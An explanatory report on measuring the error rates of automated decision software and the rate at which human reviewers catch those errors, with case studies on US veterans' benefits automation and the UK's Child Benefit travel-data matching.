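An auditor can't find some errors by checking more files, because the decision prevented the event that would have revealed them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, which arises when people see an outcome only for cases decided one way. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

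In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem at a microloan company that wanted to know whether software could replace its loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to see who was right. It had no such record for loans the officers had refused and the software would have approved, because those loans were never made.

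When loan officers refuse applicants the software would approve, an analyst can only set limits on the software's error rate. Suppose the software would approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, the officers approved 500 of those 600, and 40 of the 500 defaulted. If the other 100 would all have repaid, the software's approvals have a default rate of 6.7%. If they would all have defaulted, the rate is 23.3%. Narrowing this range requires a further assumption about the 100, such as that they resemble approved applicants with similar incomes. That assumption fails if the officers refused people because of something they noticed in an interview and never wrote down.

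*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper on predictive tools in public services, identifies overlap as the condition an evaluator needs. Overlap means that each possible decision has some chance of being made in every kind of case. A lender can create it by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of those loans will be bad. A court can hardly release a random share of the defendants it considers dangerous.

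Selective labels affect only decisions that rest on a prediction. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare assessment, financial auditing and content moderation among the fields where researchers have run into the problem. The cleaner's eligibility, by contrast, depends on what she earned last month, and her payslips show that whether or not the agency paid her. Before choosing a method, an investigator should therefore ask whether existing evidence could settle a typical case. If it could, all four methods below can work.

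### Deciding a random sample again

The most direct method is blind re-decision. An investigator takes a random sample of all the software's outputs, as they were before any corrections, and gives the underlying evidence to experienced staff who cannot see the software's answers. The staff decide each case, and another person settles any disagreement with the software's output. The share of sampled outputs found to be wrong estimates the output error rate. The share of those errors that were corrected by the final decision estimates the catch rate.

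If the true error rate is 8%, a sample of 400 should contain about 32 wrong outputs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 11%. That is precise enough to distinguish 8% from 2%, but not from 6%. Checking the sample at an hour per case takes 400 hours.

A sample used to estimate the error rate has to include outputs that nothing has flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a blind audit of 350 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled. The auditors found 62 records the model had missed and eight it had flagged wrongly. If they had checked only the flagged records, they would have found the eight wrong flags but none of the 62 misses.

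Blind re-decision assumes that the evidence in the file is complete and accurate. A person who re-decides a claim from the same faulty payroll data will reach the same wrong answer as the software, so reviewers should gather fresh evidence for some of the sample, for example by calling the employer. The method also depends heavily on reviewers applying the right standard.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. They ran 142 recorded, acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two further AI reviewers then tried to refute each one that looked important. On this strict test, 31% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error. The errors included physical examinations recorded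 in notes of telephone calls.

Fox, Markham and colleagues then reviewed the same candidate errors in 115 of the notes again under different instructions. When the reviewing model was told to refute any error it defensibly could, it confirmed at least one in 28% of the notes. When it was told to keep any error a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, that rose to 97%. A second model given the stricter instruction flagged 55%. The notes were the same each time, so the whole range comes from the standard and the reviewer. The researchers treat neither end as the true rate, which seems right, because what counts as an error in a clinical note depends partly on what the note is for.

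Benefit rules leave less room for personal judgment than clinical notes, so the range should be narrower for a payment calculation, but it may not be much narrower for questions such as whether a claimant had good cause to miss an appointment. An organisation that publishes an error rate therefore needs to publish its instructions to reviewers too, and to keep them fixed if it wants to compare years.

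The scribe study also shows why reviewers should not see the answer under test. Two clinicians judged samples that mixed the panel's confirmed errors with candidates it had rejected. One, a co-author, judged 29 of 30 items to be real errors, and the other judged 16 of 16 to be real, including all 13 that the panel had rejected. Nearly everything the software raised may have been a real error, or people asked to check a list of suspected errors may tend to agree with it. The study's design cannot distinguish these explanations. Reviewers avoid this problem when they start from the evidence and decide the case afresh.

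### Sampling accepted outputs as well as overrides

Override records are cheaper, since staff create them in the course of their work, as they do in the case of US veterans' benefits. But the override rate is not the output error rate. Staff sometimes override a correct output and often accept a wrong one, so the investigator has to sample from both groups. If *o* is the share of outputs that staff override, *p* the share of overridden outputs that really were wrong, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, then

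*e* = *op* + (1 − *o*)*q*

Suppose staff override 700 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers then blindly re-decide a sample from each group and find that 85% of the overridden outputs and 2.2% of the accepted ones were wrong. That implies 595 wrong outputs among the overrides and about 205 among the rest, or about 800 in all. The output error rate is therefore 8%, and staff caught 74% of the errors but also changed 105 outputs that were right. An analyst with only the override log would have reported a 7% error rate and missed both the 205 uncaught errors and the 105 mistaken overrides.

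The method assumes that staff record their changes as overrides. If someone instead fixed a case by retyping the wages and running it again, the method would count the accepted output as correct. An investigator can look for these corrections by searching the logs for cases that staff ran more than once.

Overrides also depend on how willing people are to disagree with a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides unusually clean evidence on it, because the study randomised whether a judge saw a fixed formula's recommendation in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The formula scored each arrested person's risk from age and criminal history and recommended either cash bail or release without payment. The judge's decision differed from the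 recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases decided without seeing it, and in 24.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it first.

An override log from the second group would thus have missed almost a fifth of the disagreement that the judge would have shown without seeing the recommendation. Seeing it pulled decisions towards it but did not measurably change how often the judge was right. The judge also did better than the formula would have done alone, as the formula tended to recommend requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. The experiment covers one county and a formula whose advice the judge was already used to rejecting, and the pull could be stronger where staff have less standing or less time.

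### Planting known errors

The catch rate is easier to measure when somebody knows in advance where the errors are. An investigator inserts wrong outputs into the normal flow of work, counts how many the staff correct, and withdraws the rest before they take effect. The number of real errors that staff corrected, divided by the catch rate, estimates the total number of real errors. If staff catch 44 of 100 planted errors and correct 352 real ones in the same month, the implied total is 352 ÷ 0.44, or 800.

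*EduPanel* describes a 2026 experiment by Dong, Lin and Lee in which twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI system's scores and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not that its scores had been altered. They rejected 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

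Some features of this experiment make human checkers look better than they would in casework. The participants had formed their own view before they saw the AI's, which few caseworkers do, and the researchers discarded planted errors that nobody could verify from the video. But scoring a video is partly a matter of opinion, and the participants' blind scores agreed only moderately, so some of the planted scores may have looked defensible. The figure is close to the quarter to a third of errors that physicians caught in AI-drafted messages. Neither is a good guide to how often reviewers would catch errors in a payment calculation that they can check against a payslip.

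A 10% false alarm rate can produce more mistaken changes than real corrections, because it applies to the much larger group of correct outputs. If staff changed 10% of the 9,200 correct outputs as well as 352 of the wrong ones, they would make 1,272 changes, and nearly three-quarters of them would be mistakes. To estimate the total number of errors, researchers have to subtract the mistaken changes before dividing by the catch rate.

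Noticing an error is also different from acting on it. Dong and colleagues let participants revise their own scores after seeing the AI's, and participants did so in 21% of instances when the AI score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping an independent judgment when the AI's score is wrong is sensible, but a log of changed scores would barely have distinguished the AI's bad outputs from its good ones.

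The main weakness of planting errors is that staff may catch them at a different rate from real errors, which may be subtler or of another kind. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI tool for finding mistakes in published AI research. The tool found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted, but the rate was 67% for mistakes in formulas and 54% for those in cross-references. In 60 real papers it raised 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them. A catch rate of 60% implies a total of about 440 mistakes. The total would be about 390 if the real mistakes were all like the inserted formula errors, and about 490 if they were all like the cross-reference errors. An investigator should therefore copy the planted errors from ones that auditors and appeal bodies have found in real cases, in roughly the same mixture.

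Even then, the planted errors will not include the kinds that nobody has ever found. Managers may also be tempted to use them to grade individual staff. Workers who expect this will look for the planted errors, so the measured catch rate will be higher than the everyday rate.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered errors from the overlap between two independent searches. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later checking what share of a new catch is marked. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*.

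Suppose two reviewers check the same batch of outputs without conferring. Reviewer A finds 60 errors, reviewer B finds 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. B's list serves as a test of A: of the 50 errors that B found, A found 30, or 60%. If A finds 60% of errors in general, then the 60 that A found are 60% of the total, and the total is 100. The general formula is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found. Together A and B found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so they missed 20. The missed errors can also come straight from the lists. A alone found 30 and B alone found 20, and *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which used the method to count unregistered deaths, multiplies those two numbers and divides by the overlap: 30 × 20 ÷ 30 = 20. For small counts, Takamatsu and colleagues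 use a variant by Chapman, which adds one to each count before dividing and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 99 instead of 100.

The calculation assumes that an error A finds is no more likely than any other to be found by B. This assumption usually fails because some errors are easier to see than others. In every column of the table, A finds 60 errors and B finds 50. In the middle column, half of the errors are easy. A finds 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, while B finds 80% and 20%. The last column includes another 50 errors that neither reviewer could see, for instance because the file contains no trace of a claimant's second job.

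| | Independent reviewers | Some errors easier to see | Some errors invisible to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of errors | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Found by both | 30 | 39 | 30 |
| Found by at least one | 80 | 71 | 80 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| Estimated missed | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Actually missed | 20 | 29 | 70 |

When reviewers find the same easy errors, the large overlap makes the search look almost complete. The last column is worse because its lists are identical to those in the first, so the investigator could not tell from the data that anything was wrong. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compared this kind of estimate with Norwegian registers, cites the statistical literature for the point that nobody can directly test the independence assumption.

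Reviewers, whether human or AI, sometimes miss the same errors. One of the videos in Dong and colleagues' experiment placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 participants accepted the explanation when they scored it unaided, but the AI system correctly flagged it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Scribe reviewers also had trouble with omissions. They confirmed 25% of the suspected fabrications but only 6% of the suspected omissions, partly because deciding what should be in a note takes more judgment than checking a dose.

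False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If ten of the 60 errors A flagged were not errors, and B did not flag them, the correct total would be 50 × 50 ÷ 30, or 83, instead of 100. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a text search with a complete index of a huge computer-checked proof. About 82% of the search tool's matches were right, and the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. The two biases can partly cancel, so a plausible total does not prove that the method worked.

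Choosing reviewers who work differently helps more than choosing a better formula. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested five estimators in simulations and found none that was unbiased in every scenario. The Bohol researchers found that two of their official record systems depended heavily on each other, so they merged them and compared the result with church records. An agency should treat two reviewers who share a checklist and a supervisor as one search, and compare their findings with those of someone who phones claimants and employers. A third search is better still. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because the overlap between two cannot show whether they depend on each other. It also notes that positive dependence makes the estimated total too low, so an estimate from two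 similar reviewers who raise few false alarms is best read as a minimum.

### Which rate counts

People who run these systems often object that the output error rate doesn't matter, because staff review is part of the design and claimants are affected only by what is sent out afterwards. Great Britain's medical device rules reflect this view. According to Fox, Markham and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary. Critics answer that the review hides a defect and leaves staff to deal with it. They can point out that regulators are relying on clinicians to catch errors at a rate that the scribe census did not measure and that clinicians under pressure may not sustain.

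Both positions are right about some decisions. Of the two systems in the first section that share a released error rate of 2%, A is the less accurate and B the more accurate. Suppose volume doubles from 10,000 cases with no new staff, and the catch rate halves.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Output error rate | 8% | 2.5% |
| Catch rate now | 75% | 20% |
| Released error rate now | 2% | 2% |
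| Catch rate after volume doubles | 37.5% | 10% |
| Released error rate after volume doubles | 5% | 2.25% |
| Errors released in 20,000 cases | 1,000 | 450 |

The released rate is the right measure of current harm. The agency can use it to work out how many people it is treating wrongly, how much it may owe them, and whether it meets a legal standard, and the two systems are equal on all of these. A manager thinking of cutting reviewers, taking on more cases or extending the software to another office needs the output error rate and the catch rate separately. So does anyone deciding whether to renew the contract, because the agency is paying system A's supplier for accuracy that agency staff provide.

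In the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge alone, the judge with the formula and the formula alone, and the formula alone performed worst. That result matters a great deal to a county that plans to replace its judges with the formula, but a county that plans to keep them can disregard it, since its judges did as well with the formula as without it.

Critics need to be careful about what they call a wrong output. A data match, for example, is only a prompt to investigate. If 90 matches in 100 have an innocent explanation, the software has created 90 investigations, and the time spent on them belongs in the count of hours, but it has not made 90 wrong decisions. If staff confirm matches without investigating, however, those 90 matches do become wrong decisions. Planting known innocent matches in the queue would show whether staff investigate.

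The catch rate under new conditions is also hard to predict from the current one. Halving it in the table was an assumption, which the agency could test before changing anyone's staffing. It could give one team twice the usual number of cases for a few weeks, plant errors in that team's work and in another team's, and compare the two catch rates.

### Measuring the old process the same way

An output error rate of 8% is alarming only if caseworkers did better. The old manual process also had first drafts that supervisors corrected, mistakes nobody noticed, and claimants who gave up. If an agency applies blind re-decision to the new software but relies on complaint figures for the old process, the software will look worse even if it makes fewer mistakes. If the agency instead compares the errors left after many reviewers have checked the software's output with the errors in caseworkers' first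 drafts, the comparison will favour the software.

Fox, Markham and colleagues say their 31% rate cannot show whether AI scribes are worse than what they replaced, because they had no clinician-written notes for the same consultations. They also cite a scribe vendor's comparison, which found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. The vendor had an interest in the result and relied on a single yes-or-no rating. Still, the 11-point gap is much smaller than the one readers would infer from a 31% rate if they assumed that physicians rarely invent content.

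An agency can avoid this by mixing old manual decisions with new automated ones, removing anything that identifies which is which, and giving them all to the same reviewers with the same instructions. The two sets should contain similar kinds of case, so if the software handles only simple claims, the manual decisions should also come from simple claims. If the old records contain only final decisions, the agency can compare the released error rates of the two processes but not their output error rates.

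A randomised launch gives a stronger comparison, even under selective labels. Suppose 1,000 arrested people come before a judge who works unaided, and another 1,000, allocated at random, come before the same judge with software. Unaided, the judge releases 600, of whom 480 stay out of trouble. With the software, the judge releases 590, of whom 475 do. Nobody knows the number in each group, *X*, who would have stayed out of trouble if released, but because the allocation was random, *X* is about the same in both. The judge wrongly held *X* − 480 people without the software and *X* − 475 with it, so the judge wrongly held about five more people with the software. The judge also wrongly released five fewer, since 115 of those released got into trouble instead of 120.

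*X* cancels out, so the comparison is valid even though neither group's error rate is known. This is the central result of Ben-Michael and colleagues' framework, and it assumes that the software affects people only through the judge's decision. It also requires some cases to keep going through the old process after the new one starts, which an agency has to arrange before the launch.

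## Veterans' benefits in the United States: overrides and quality checks

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) keeps override records of the kind that the sampling methods above rely on, and in some offices they go back to 2017. VA compensates veterans whose illness or injury comes from military service, and pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who die of such an illness or injury. It paid over $195 billion in compensation in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from Congress's audit agency. VA's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, has examined several of the tools that help decide these claims. Each time, auditors checked a random sample of cases against the evidence.

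### What the software does

The rating system, VBMS-R, works by fixed rules. A claims processor reads the medical evidence and enters the details, and calculators suggest a disability rating or a payment start date. Warnings appear when an entry may conflict with a regulation. The processor can override a warning or a suggestion but has to record a reason.

A second tool gathers evidence. In the version the auditors examined, a rule-based search program pulled blood pressure readings and medicines from a veteran's records and listed them on a summary sheet for the processor. VA has since added AI to this stage. According to U.S. Medicine, a trade newspaper, the AI fills in the memos that staff need for toxic exposure claims.

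Only the third tool decides claims by itself. It reads scanned death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules to the data. If a survivor's claim meets every rule, the software grants the benefit, authorises the payment and writes the letter. It passes every other claim to staff, so in principle it can pay the wrong person or the wrong amount but cannot wrongly refuse anyone.

### Fifty thousand overrides

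For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026), auditors studied overrides in the rating system from April to September 2024. VBA is the Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that handles claims. Its dashboard listed 56,120 overrides, but the auditors estimated that about 5,400 of these did not belong in the count, for example because processors had reversed them before finishing the case. They checked 244 of the rest:

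| Type of override | Estimated number | Sampled | Unwarranted in sample | Estimated unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that a repeat medical examination may not be allowed | 660 | 137 | 85 | 480 |
| Warning about paying twice for the same symptoms | 25,950 | 61 | 11 | 4,680 |
| Warning about extra payment for housebound veterans | 11,370 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Disability rating calculator | 12,610 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
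| Start date calculator | 160 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 50,750 | 244 | 96 | 5,160 |

The auditors deliberately oversampled the rare examination overrides, so the raw sample greatly overstates how often staff were wrong to override. About 39% of the sampled overrides were unwarranted, compared with only about 10% of all overrides. That leaves about 45,600 warranted overrides.

Both totals are rough. The estimate for double payment is based on 11 cases, and the auditors' 90% confidence interval for all unwarranted overrides is about 3,000 to 7,300. The zeros are also uncertain. If 12% of the rating calculator overrides had been unwarranted, a sample of 24 would still have contained none about one time in 20.

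In fiscal year 2025, VBA's own staff reviewed overrides of the same calculator and judged only about 64% of them accurate. At that rate, a sample of 24 with no errors would be almost impossible, so the two groups must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of case. If VBA's figure is right for the whole period, about 4,500 of the supposedly warranted overrides were also mistakes.

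### Why a warranted override may not be a software error

An override is warranted, meaning the processor decided correctly, if it follows regulation, policy and procedure. A warranted override does not necessarily mean the software was wrong, because a warning is often only a prompt to check again. For example, the system may warn about paying twice when a veteran has two foot conditions with different symptoms. If the processor checks, finds no overlap and overrides the warning, neither the processor nor the software has made a mistake. In a case that the auditors did object to, a processor counted the same foot pain towards both flat feet and plantar fasciitis (a painful inflammation under the heel), and VA overpaid the veteran by about $3,700.

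Calculator overrides are a better guide to software errors because the calculators propose an answer. Processors overrode them about 12,800 times, and all 36 overrides in the sample were warranted. Some probably corrected a rule that lagged behind current policy, and others dealt with evidence that did not fit the calculator's questions. An engineer would need to fix the outdated rules but might reasonably leave the evidence that doesn't fit to staff.

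The auditors did not say how many claims the overrides came from, but other figures allow an estimate. VA completed its one millionth claim of fiscal year 2024 on 4 March, according to The American Legion's *VA hits 1 million 2024 processed benefits claims in record time* (2024). *VA Sees Record Rise in Benefits Delivery, But Promises Even More*, from the Military Officers Association of America, gives a total of 2.5 million for the year, which ended on 30 September. VA therefore completed about 1.5 million claims in just under seven months, and at that rate would have completed about 1.3 million in the six months under review. The true number cannot be much higher, because the busiest month of 2024 had 237,280 claims, according to VA's *Claims and Benefits*, and six such months would total 1.4 million.

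Staff recorded about four overrides per 100 claims, of which about one involved a calculator. Neither figure is an error rate for the software, because claims often cover several conditions and can produce several overrides, and because nobody sampled the calculator results that processors accepted. Processors overrode the start date calculator only about 160 times in six months, although an earlier inspector general's report had found that it produced inaccurate dates. They don't have to use it, so some presumably worked out the date themselves without recording an override. Others may have accepted a wrong date.

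### Death benefits granted without a person

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024 and found a legal or procedural deficiency in nearly every decision or letter. None of the 160 decisions listed the evidence properly, and 145 of the letters left out the "favorable findings", which are facts the agency has accepted in the claimant's favour.

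These are faults in the paperwork, and the evidence supported most of the grants, so the headline of Weston (2026), *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, is misleading. The missing findings can still harm survivors. A favourable finding binds officials who look at the claim later, unless it was clearly mistaken, but a survivor who has never seen it in writing will find it hard to rely on it.

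The auditors estimated separately that at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. They reported the bottom of the plausible range because only nine of the 160 cases had such an error. Their central estimate was 418 decisions (about 5%) and $6.7 million. The errors included grants for deaths that the evidence did not connect to military service, and missing allowances for surviving spouses who needed a carer. Complaints would probably have revealed few of these errors, even the underpayments, because a widow who has never heard of the allowance is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

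VBA had a quality check for automated decisions, but it was less rigorous than the one for manual claims. Reviewers used a checklist to confirm that the software had read the data correctly, followed its own rules and reached the right outcome. The checklist did not cover whether the letter met all the legal requirements. An error in the rules would pass, because the software was following them.

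VBA agreed to revise the checklist but said it would never match the manual one, which exists to catch variation between people. That is a reasonable argument for checking fewer automated cases, since a rule treats every case the same way, but a weak one for checking fewer things in each case. All 160 decisions failed the evidence requirement, so a reviewer who checked any one of them against the manual checklist would have found the fault.

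In April 2020 a VBA analyst reported through the agency's defect tracking system that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The office in charge concluded that the letter and the decision together met the legal duty, and closed the report the same month. When the auditors examined 20 further decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

VBA disputes part of this. It told the auditors that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements" and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings, although its own pension staff had agreed with the findings the year before. After the auditors presented their early results in March 2025, VA also removed from its manual the requirement for a long explanation of each decision, which 159 of the 160 decisions had failed to meet. The change had some justification, since staff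 reported that processors who worked by hand often wrote short explanations too. But it removed about 7,900 deficiencies without altering the software, so a later audit could show a large improvement that survivors would not notice.

The inspector general found errors in 83% of 12,500 automated burial claims, according to the trade news site MeriTalk, but the software handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly. Most of the errors were in payments for transporting a veteran's body to the grave, where the software sometimes refused claims it should have passed to staff. About 2,000 families were underpaid by a total of $1.9 million.

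Those refusals are hard to reconcile with what VA has told Congress. Margarita Devlin, VBA's principal deputy under secretary, said VA's automation "will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. She may have meant only disability claims. The 2022 PACT Act also required VA to explain how its plans would follow the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plan VA sent to Congress did not mention that software was granting death benefits by itself. VA's lawyers regard the principle as an aspiration rather than a requirement.

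### Evidence summaries that saved no reading

The summary sheets began as a pilot for claims about high blood pressure in December 2021. The VA Office of Inspector General checked 60 of the first 183 claims for its report *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023). It found faults in 28 of the sheets and wrong decisions in 16 of the claims. One sheet included a blood pressure reading dated 1 January 1902, more than 50 years before the veteran was born, and listed several oxygen levels as blood pressure.

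The 16 wrong decisions, or 27%, are released errors, and the software did not cause all of them. The auditors mainly blamed the office running the pilot, whose guidance to staff differed from VBA's manual. In one case, the sheet showed two readings from the same day but missed a third. The processor appears to have relied on the sheet and raised the veteran's rating, which the three readings together did not justify. The auditors reviewed only pilot claims, so their figure does not show whether processors working without the sheets did better.

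The sheets were meant to save processors time, but each one carried a disclaimer instructing processors to check the other medical records themselves. Processors said the sheets were less helpful than expected because they still had to verify the information. The auditors concluded that the sheets did not reduce the work of reading the evidence. In the formula for cleanup hours, the checking time per case, *k*, stayed about the same, and the software added some errors of its own.

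VBA's quality checks missed nearly all of this. Its local reviewers examined 167 of the sheets and reported 100% accuracy, including on those the auditors had found deficient. A contractor who later took over the task found deficiencies on every sheet examined. One leader of the pilot suggested that the local reviewers were wrong for the job because they were not experts in automation. VBA's ordinary quality system had checked only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. If 27% of decisions were wrong, a sample of three would contain no errors about 39% of the time.

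The share of faulty sheets rose from 11 of 30 in the first half of the audit to 17 of 30 in the second. The increase could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. VBA nevertheless added 56 more medical conditions to the programme by January 2023. The VA Office of Inspector General did not close its recommendation to make the sheets accurate until December 2025, more than two years after making it.

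### Faster decisions and what staff report

VA's best argument for automation is that it could save time. Paul Shute, who used to run VA's benefits automation, told the news site The War Horse that gathering and digesting evidence accounts for about 86% of the time a claim is pending. If that is right, software that finds documents could shorten the largest delay even if people still make every decision. According to MeriTalk, VA reports that its average processing time fell from 141.5 days to 80.7 days between January 2025 and early 2026, and that it completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025. Government Executive (2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposes $130 million for automation and AI to speed up claims and reduce errors.

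It is unclear how much of the gain comes from automation. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, an investigation by the Washington news site NOTUS, reports that VBA hired 7,300 extra claims processors in anticipation of the PACT Act, that unfinished claims had already fallen by nearly half before January 2025, and that VA later reinstated mandatory overtime. In 2022 a VA technology official told the auditors that staff could not yet determine the pilot's effect on speed, and that any gain might come from giving the pilot's claims priority.

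VA also says that accuracy has improved. MeriTalk reports its figure as 94.02%, while NOTUS reports that about 83% of claims are free of errors, up from about 79% in 2024. The higher figure may count decisions on individual conditions rather than whole claims. If 94% of those decisions are right and a typical claim covers three conditions, about 83% of claims will contain no error. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs the inspector general's audits, told NOTUS that her office finds a higher error rate than VA does because VA's reviewers use a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any breach of policy or law.

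*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation published on 5 November, reports less favourable accounts from employees, who say a tool designed to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to a denial. At a hearing in July, Representative Nikki Budzinski had said that some VA employees reported incorrect information from the claims technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). These accounts are good evidence that such errors occur, and they match what the auditors found on the summary sheets. They cannot show how common the errors are, since employees with a bad experience are more likely to talk to a reporter.

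The employees who spoke to NOTUS mostly blamed the pressure to produce. Processors who miss their targets can lose their jobs, and one lawyer for veterans said some staff have an incentive to approve whatever the AI suggests. The number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which a more senior official looks at a decision again, has doubled since January 2025. More wrong decisions could explain the increase, but so could slower reviews or the rise in the number of claims VA decides.

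VA's backlog count also hides some of the cleanup work. A claim joins the backlog after 125 days. If VA wrongly denies a claim and the veteran appeals, the 125 days start over, so the claim leaves the backlog while the veteran is still waiting. Much of the work then falls to people outside the claims offices. One law firm told NOTUS that it emails VA's decision-makers 10 to 15 times a week about things they missed on a claim. A veteran with lung and mobility problems sent a new doctor's note to support his claims, and VA denied him again within days without assessing it.

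### Why the corrections went unread

From January 2018, VBA required the quality team in each office to review overrides, decide whether each was warranted, and tell the processor if it was not. VBA deleted the procedure from its manual in February 2019 and dropped the requirement in July 2020. It did so partly because listing the overrides was slow and processors had already reversed some of them. VBA had also found that most overrides were correct.

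That last reason makes sense only if the reviews are meant to catch staff mistakes. Correct overrides are the ones most likely to reveal a bad rule, so a log full of them is a good reason to check the software. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the override process was designed partly to improve the rating system, but the reviews that VBA abandoned were aimed at individual processors.

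At the time of the audit, all four offices that the auditors visited had overrides awaiting review from 2017 or 2018, and one had more than 15,000. Some quality staff had no access to the review screen, and others did not know that it existed. The screen had no good filter, so users had to go through it one page at a time, and headquarters staff could not see the log entries at all. VBA had never published guidance on what a justification should contain. About 4,700 overrides were warranted but had written reasons that did not explain the decision, so an engineer reading them would not learn why the processor had disagreed with the software.

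Checking a sample of the overrides would take much less work than reviewing the whole backlog. At ten minutes each, 15,000 overrides would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A random sample of 300 would take 50 hours, and the inspector general's national estimate came from 298 cases. When VBA's headquarters staff examined overrides of the examination warning in fiscal year 2024, they found that only about 56% were accurate. They later asked for changes to the software, which VBA had not made by December 2025.

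Whoever reads the data also needs enough authority to act on it. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports the case of a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist on a temporary federal appointment, who tested a VA tool in 2021. The tool was a trained classifier that VA expected to cut three to five days from each decision. The fellow analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average and by nine weeks in complicated cases. VA repackaged the tool with the classifier unchanged and put it back into use. It withdrew the tool that July, after concluding that the model probably did not shorten waiting times, and removed the fellow the same month. In September 2026 a federal appeals court allowed the fellow's whistleblower case to proceed. The court has not ruled on whether the removal was retaliation,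 but VA's own reason for withdrawing the tool supports the fellow's main finding.

VBA accepted all five recommendations in the override review. It plans to define what counts as a valid justification and, by the end of December 2026, to restart the reviews with feedback to individual processors and replace the dashboard. None of the recommendations explicitly calls for VBA to sort the warranted overrides by rule and send the results to the people who maintain the software. That gap will matter more if VA goes ahead with generative AI, which it expects to be able to handle document intake and preliminary decisions, according to Thomas. A generative model's errors may follow no single pattern, so the overrides would be one of the few records of where it goes wrong.

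## Fraud detection: wrongly flagged claimants and bank customers

Fraud detection software picks out people to investigate, whereas VA's rating software proposes answers that staff can override. A wrong pick does little harm until someone acts on it, so the amount of cleanup depends heavily on what the organisation does between the flag and the penalty. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, changed what it did at this stage between the pilot and the launch of a scheme to find families who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives enough figures to work out the effect of the change.

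### How the Child Benefit scheme worked

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may not hear from a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, and claims from people who had left the country were among the most common causes.

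The scheme used data matching, not machine learning. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which is responsible for borders. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. It advised HMRC that the records could not establish where anyone lived. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the data include people who cancelled or missed their flight. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, from The Detail, a news site that helped uncover the problems, mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry or train also appeared to be still abroad, as did people who flew from Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland across the land border.

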